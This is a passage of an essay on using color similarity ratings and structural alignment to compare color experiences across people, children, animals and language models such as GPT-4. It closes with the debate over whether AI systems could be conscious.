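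Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, argues that this possibility isn't logically coherent, because nobody can coherently specify two different sets of experiences with the same relations. It is difficult to say how Ben's red would differ from Ann's without mentioning a relation that they don't share, but there might be a difference that we lack the words for. Defining the redness of red by its relations to other color experiences, an approach that *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* (2026) describes, doesn't settle the question either. A perfect match would then guarantee the same redness, but Palmer would reply that the definition leaves out what is in dispute.

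Adding more relations helps somewhat. Van Gulick (1999), in *Out of sight but not out of mind*, accepts that the constraint sets plausible limits but points out that color experience also depends on relations to things other than colors. Swapping color experiences might preserve every similarity among colors and still break, say, the association of red with warmth. Kawakita and colleagues likewise want future studies to include comparisons across the senses. But Palmer could make the same argument about the larger structure.

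I think the best reply to Palmer draws on biology.

 

Lockhead and Huettel (1999), in *Isomorphisms and subjective colors*, argue that the barrier Palmer describes affects all knowledge and becomes less distinct as theories get stronger. Scientists routinely accept claims about things they can't observe because the claims belong to a successful theory. If a theory explained how brain processes produce color experience, and Ann's and Ben's brains worked alike in the relevant ways, we could reasonably infer that their experiences were alike too. Viger, replying to Palmer in the same year, argues that the brain actively produces experience through processes that science can investigate, so there is no passive inner observer who could see different colors while everything else stayed the same.

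This reply makes a hidden difference less likely, but its support comes from biology. The ratings are evidence only that the structures match. Lockhead and Huettel's data have the same limit because they also concern relations. They found that the perceived relations among colors were about as similar for pigments as for the illusory colors that flickering bars produce. Palmer saw the most promise in biological interventions on a single person, who could compare their own experiences before and after.

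### Allen's objection

Allen challenges the use of whole structures on different grounds. *New Scientist* had called the 93-color study the strongest evidence yet that people share the same experiences of color. Allen considers this a mistake, and takes the hypothesis behind the research to be that people with the same overall structure have identical experiences and people with different structures have different ones. The first half is a stronger claim than Kawakita and colleagues make, although Tsuchiya comes close to it in his slides: "If the relations are the same, the two are the same."

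The objection is that a single difference changes relations throughout the structure, so if Ben sees red differently from Ann, he must also see every other color differently. In a set of 93 colors, each color has 92 distances to the others. If only red moves, its distance to each of the other 92 colors can change, and each of those colors then has one changed distance too. If a color experience is nothing more than its full set of relations, all 93 experiences are now different. No two people's structures are likely to agree exactly, so it would follow that no two people share any color experience.

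The natural reply is to replace the all-or-nothing standard with degrees of similarity. Kawakita and colleagues already describe their method as a measure of how closely two structures agree. By this standard, Ben's red could differ greatly from Ann's while his blue is almost the same, because red has changed in up to 92 relations and blue in only one.

This reply works only with a rule for combining the relations. Blue has barely moved if the rule averages the changes, but it may have moved about as much as red if the rule takes the largest single change, and then Allen's problem returns. The matching rate can't serve as the rule, because it fell nearly to chance between the two populations while their tables still correlated at 0.66. Using an alignment to decide which colors correspond, and then comparing the distances color by color, would come closer to such a rule.

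## What can the method show about young children, animals and AI systems?

The experiments described so far relied on adults who could follow instructions and knew what "similar" meant. Young children may lose interest or misunderstand, animals can't take instructions, and a language model can readily rate colors it has never been shown. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, call for a test that would help decide which of these, among others, are conscious. Similarity ratings are not such a test, because researchers use them to compare experiences they already assume exist. That assumption is much safer for a four-year-old than for a language model.

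### Young children

In 2025, Moriguchi, Watanabe and colleagues, including Zeleznikow-Johnston and Tsuchiya, published a version of the task that some three-year-olds can do. According to Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?*, Japanese children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children aged 6 to 8, and Japanese adults rated pairs drawn from nine colors on four levels, from "very similar" to "very dissimilar". Some took part online and others in person, on a computer or a touch panel. Nine colors make only 36 pairs of different colors, few enough for one child to rate them all, so the researchers could compare individual children with the adult average.

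The structures were very similar across ages and in both countries. This surprised Moriguchi, who works at Kyoto University, because children's understanding and use of color names change so much over the same years. If the ratings mostly reflected names, the structure should have changed too, so the result is some evidence that the task measures more than vocabulary. The evidence is weaker for the youngest children, because only about half of the three-year-olds finished the touch-panel version and gave reliable answers, and those who did may have been unusually mature. Many children also know some color words by that age, so we can't tell what their structures were like before they learned any.

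The team also reported small age differences, with older children rating certain pairs more like adults did. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, argue that these differences could be noise. For each simulated child, they took a randomly chosen adult's ratings and replaced some of them with random answers, from 20% at age three down to 5% at age twelve. They then added more noise, again with larger amounts at younger ages. The simulated children showed the same age differences as the real ones.

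This happens because the scale has ends. Suppose every adult gives a pair the lowest score, 1 out of 4. If three-year-olds see the pair the same way but answer at random 20% of the time, their average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.3. For twelve-year-olds, with 5% random answers, it is 1.08. The average falls with age even though both groups see the pair the same way.

The simulation undermines the evidence for age differences but fits the main finding well. If adult ratings plus noise can reproduce the children's data, those data are not evidence that children's color qualia have a different structure. The team's published reply to Bosten and Franklin is titled "Children's color qualia structure is similar to adults'".

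Bosten and Franklin's other criticism applies to the whole program. Researchers had for decades made maps from color similarity ratings, including children's, and described them as maps of color appearance. Bosten and Franklin think the new study mainly adds the word "qualia". They point out that models of basic color signals account well for such maps, and that a developmental change anywhere from the cones to the cortex could alter the ratings, so the task can't isolate the processes specific to color experience.

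They are right that it can't, but this doesn't show that the ratings bypass experience. Signals from the cones presumably help determine what red looks like, so a model of those signals could predict the ratings because it predicts the experiences. The study directly establishes that children judge color similarity much as adults do. To draw conclusions about children's experience, we have to assume that a child's judgments express how the colors look to the child. That is reasonable, since a child's eyes and brain are much like an adult's. But correlating a child's ratings with the adult average is a supervised comparison, so it doesn't test whether some other pairing of colors would fit just as well.

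### Animals

Zeleznikow-Johnston has not published a version of the color task for animals. Such a version would have to work without words, and probably without asking for similarity judgments. Even three- and four-year-olds usually fail to match a pair of identical items to another identical pair, and so do animals in most studies. Rating how alike two colors are also requires a judgment about a relation, so it may be beyond most species.

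Telling colors apart is easier. *Quality-space theory in olfaction* explains how to build a space of qualities from discrimination alone. Each quality's position depends on which other qualities an individual can only just distinguish from it, and averaging over individuals gives a space for the species. The article is about smell, but the same procedure could work for animal color vision. An experimenter could show an animal three color patches, two of them identical, and reward it for choosing the odd one out. The more often the animal confuses two colors, the lower their value in the dissimilarity matrix.

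Animals rarely confuse clearly different colors, so a test based on confusions would place red as far from orange as from blue. The experimenter could instead count the just-noticeable steps between colors, say 12 from red to orange and 40 from red to blue (invented numbers), but the number of steps may not match how different two distant colors look. The experimenter could also reward an animal for responding to one color and then see how readily it responds to others. In either case, the experimenter must not reward the animal for treating orange as similar to red, because that training would create the structure the test is supposed to find.

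Existing studies offer parts of such a test. In 1971, Wright and Cumming trained pigeons to match colored lights and then presented lights of intermediate wavelengths. The birds' choices showed where they divided the spectrum into categories, but not the distances between all pairs of colors. Pigeons also have four types of cones for color vision, while people have three. Ordinary screens mix three lights chosen for human eyes, so a patch that matches the color of a ripe orange for us might not match it for a pigeon.

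A complete matrix of an animal's color discriminations would show how they fit together and whether human colors align with them, but not that the animal experiences color. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can locate objects that they report not seeing, so discrimination can occur without any experience that the person can report. Inferring that an animal experiences color therefore requires assuming that its discriminations come with experience. That assumption is modest for a macaque, whose eyes and visual cortex resemble ours, and much larger for a bee.

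### GPT-4 and the 93 colors

Language models, by contrast, can easily give ratings in the same form as people's. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) compared the human ratings of 93 colors with ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now several generations old. Zeleznikow-Johnston again contributed the human data, while Kawakita collected the models' answers.

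In the main experiment, Kawakita and colleagues presented colors to the models only as text. They gave each model the hex codes of two colors, the six-character codes that web designers use (#FF0000 is pure red), and asked it to rate how different the colors were from 0 to 7. They collected five complete sets of ratings from each model and averaged them. For comparison, they calculated the distances between colors in two standard color spaces, RGB and LAB. RGB uses the amounts of red, green and blue light that the hex code specifies, while LAB is designed so that distances roughly follow visible differences. They then used GWOT to align each model's average ratings and each color space's distances with the average ratings of the color-neurotypical participants.

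| Compared with people | Correlation | Colors matched, out of 93 | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 | 11.8% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4 | 4.3% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5 | 5.4% |

GPT-4 evidently did more than calculate distances from the numbers in the color codes, since distances in RGB and LAB both matched people's judgments barely better than chance. A version of GPT-4 that received color patches as images did slightly worse than the version that received text. The study can't show why GPT-4 did so much better than GPT-3.5, because the models differed in several ways, including GPT-4's training on images.

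GPT-4's 91.4% and the 51% that two groups of people achieved don't show that GPT-4 resembles people more than they resemble one another, because the two figures come from very different amounts of data. For each human group, the team used only 75 ratings from each of 128 people, or about two ratings per pair of colors. For the comparison with GPT-4, the team averaged the ratings of all 426 color-neurotypical participants, who had each given 324 ratings (162 pairs, twice each), for a total of more than 30 per pair. Averaging that many ratings removes much of the noise that makes the algorithm confuse neighboring colors. A fair comparison would align GPT-4 with one of the groups of 128. The figures in the table can be compared with each other because they all use the same human average.

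### Looking inside the models

Kawakita and colleagues left open whether GPT-4 represents colors internally as people do, and suggested examining its internal activity, which they could not access. Later researchers have done this with models whose inner workings are public. Such a model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Researchers can compute a dissimilarity matrix from the distances between these lists, without asking the model for ratings.

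In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) gave hex codes for colors to several language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models' representations of the colors had little overall order in the early layers. Somewhat later, they formed a circle like the human color wheel, but the circle deteriorated toward the output. They caution that this is evidence of a similar organization, not of human-like perception.

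Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) reached a less favorable result in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, using six models and color descriptions in many languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models' internal structures scored between 0 and 0.2 against LAB, and between 0.15 and 0.7 when compared across languages. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn how people talk about color more than how people see it. But LAB failed to align with people's ratings in the GPT-4 study, so a model could agree poorly with LAB and still agree well with people.

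Which image-trained model seems most human depends on which human data researchers choose. In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) compared eleven such models with a model of human color categories that was based on a survey of 2,496 people and allowed a color to belong partly to several categories. The closest were two "masked autoencoders", which learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures and receive no words. Their correlation with the human structure was about 0.67, while no other model exceeded 0.58. But in an earlier comparison by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, which Igali and Shamoi describe, the closest match to human similarity ratings came from CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions.

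Language appears to matter more for objects than for color categories. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025) used GWOT to align 27 networks with human similarity judgments of 1,854 objects. Some CLIP models matched about 20% of the objects, while networks that learned from images without labels or captions did no better than chance.

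### From matching structure to experience

None of these matches shows that a model experiences color. Allen makes this point about language models, and Kawakita and colleagues hold that matching structure is necessary but not sufficient for shared experience. They repeat this in *Response to Open Review of Kawakita et al., 2023*, replying to two reviewers who thought they had claimed more.

The match isn't even much evidence of experience, because there is another good explanation for it. People have written a great deal about colors and hex codes, and a model can learn the relations from that text. The effect of a match on the odds that a model has color experience is:

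odds after = odds before × P(match if it has experience) / P(match if it has none)

If learning from human text would make a match 90% likely in either case, the fraction is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and the odds don't change. With children, the odds were already high before anyone collected ratings, because of everything else we know about them. We can then use the ratings to learn something about what their experience is like.

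The prompt makes the problem worse because it began by telling the model that people had described pairs of colors, so a good answer was a prediction of what people would say. Researchers could check this by asking a model to answer as a color-blind person would. If its ratings then matched the color-atypical structure just as well, that would be further evidence that its original ratings were predictions about people rather than reports of its own experience.

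A mismatch would also tell us little. If two experiences must have the same relations to be the same, a real difference in structure would count against a model having our color experiences, but not against it having experiences of some other kind. Color-blind people are conscious, yet their average structure matched only 7 of the 93 colors in the color-neurotypical one, while GPT-3.5's matched 11. Using the matching rate to measure how human-like an experience is would therefore rank GPT-3.5 above color-blind people. And since a model's answers may not express any experience it has, a mismatch might only mean that it interprets hex codes poorly.

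Matching internal activity would be somewhat more informative than matching answers. It could show that a model organizes colors in a human-like way before it produces any rating, so the resemblance isn't just something it learned to put in its answers. But the internal structure could itself come from patterns in text or, for the masked autoencoders, in pictures. In a person, scientists can look for brain activity that changes when the person's reported experience changes. Nobody knows which layer of a language model, if any, would correspond to experience, and a researcher who searches dozens of layers for the best match will tend to overstate the resemblance.

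### The dispute over conscious AI

Researchers disagree about whether any such evidence could bear on AI consciousness. In a 2026 article in *Nature*, the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Giulio Tononi and the philosopher Ned Block argued that "silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious", however intelligent it is. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, identifies three parts to their case: intelligence and consciousness are different things, there are problems with the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness, and some theories hold that consciousness depends on what a system is made of. Seth had made a similar case in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), arguing that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation.

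Fleming, a neuroscientist, criticizes the first part because Seth, Block and Tononi define intelligence so broadly that it covers performing any function. Any capacity a psychologist could measure in an AI system then counts as intelligence, however closely it resembles consciousness in people, so no experiment could provide evidence for AI consciousness. Fleming would rather study functions that research has linked to consciousness in people, such as metacognition (judging one's own mental states) and making information available throughout the mind. Fleming considers it an empirical question whether these functions need biology, and it seems arbitrary to suspect that consciousness needs biology but planning and imagination don't.

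One could reply that the difference isn't arbitrary, because silicon machines can already do a great deal of problem-solving, while nobody has shown that consciousness can run on silicon. But Fleming's criticism applies to this reply too. If every measurable capacity counts only as intelligence, it is hard to see how anyone could show that consciousness can run on silicon. The other two parts of the case don't depend on the broad definition, and Fleming's post mostly doesn't address them.

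The color results don't favor either side. For Seth, Block and Tononi, rating colors is one more function an intelligent system can perform. Fleming is more open to behavioral evidence, but similarity ratings don't measure metacognition or how widely information is available. Fleming also agrees that fluent language can lead people to see minds in chatbots.

Zeleznikow-Johnston's work on GPT-4 doesn't place him on either side, since the paper never mentions consciousness. His interview on the Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Podcast* concerned brain preservation and personal identity, which raise the related question of whether a computer emulation of someone's brain would be conscious. Similarity ratings could not answer that either, because an emulation that accurately copied how a person's brain processes color would give the same ratings as the person, whether or not it experienced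 anything.
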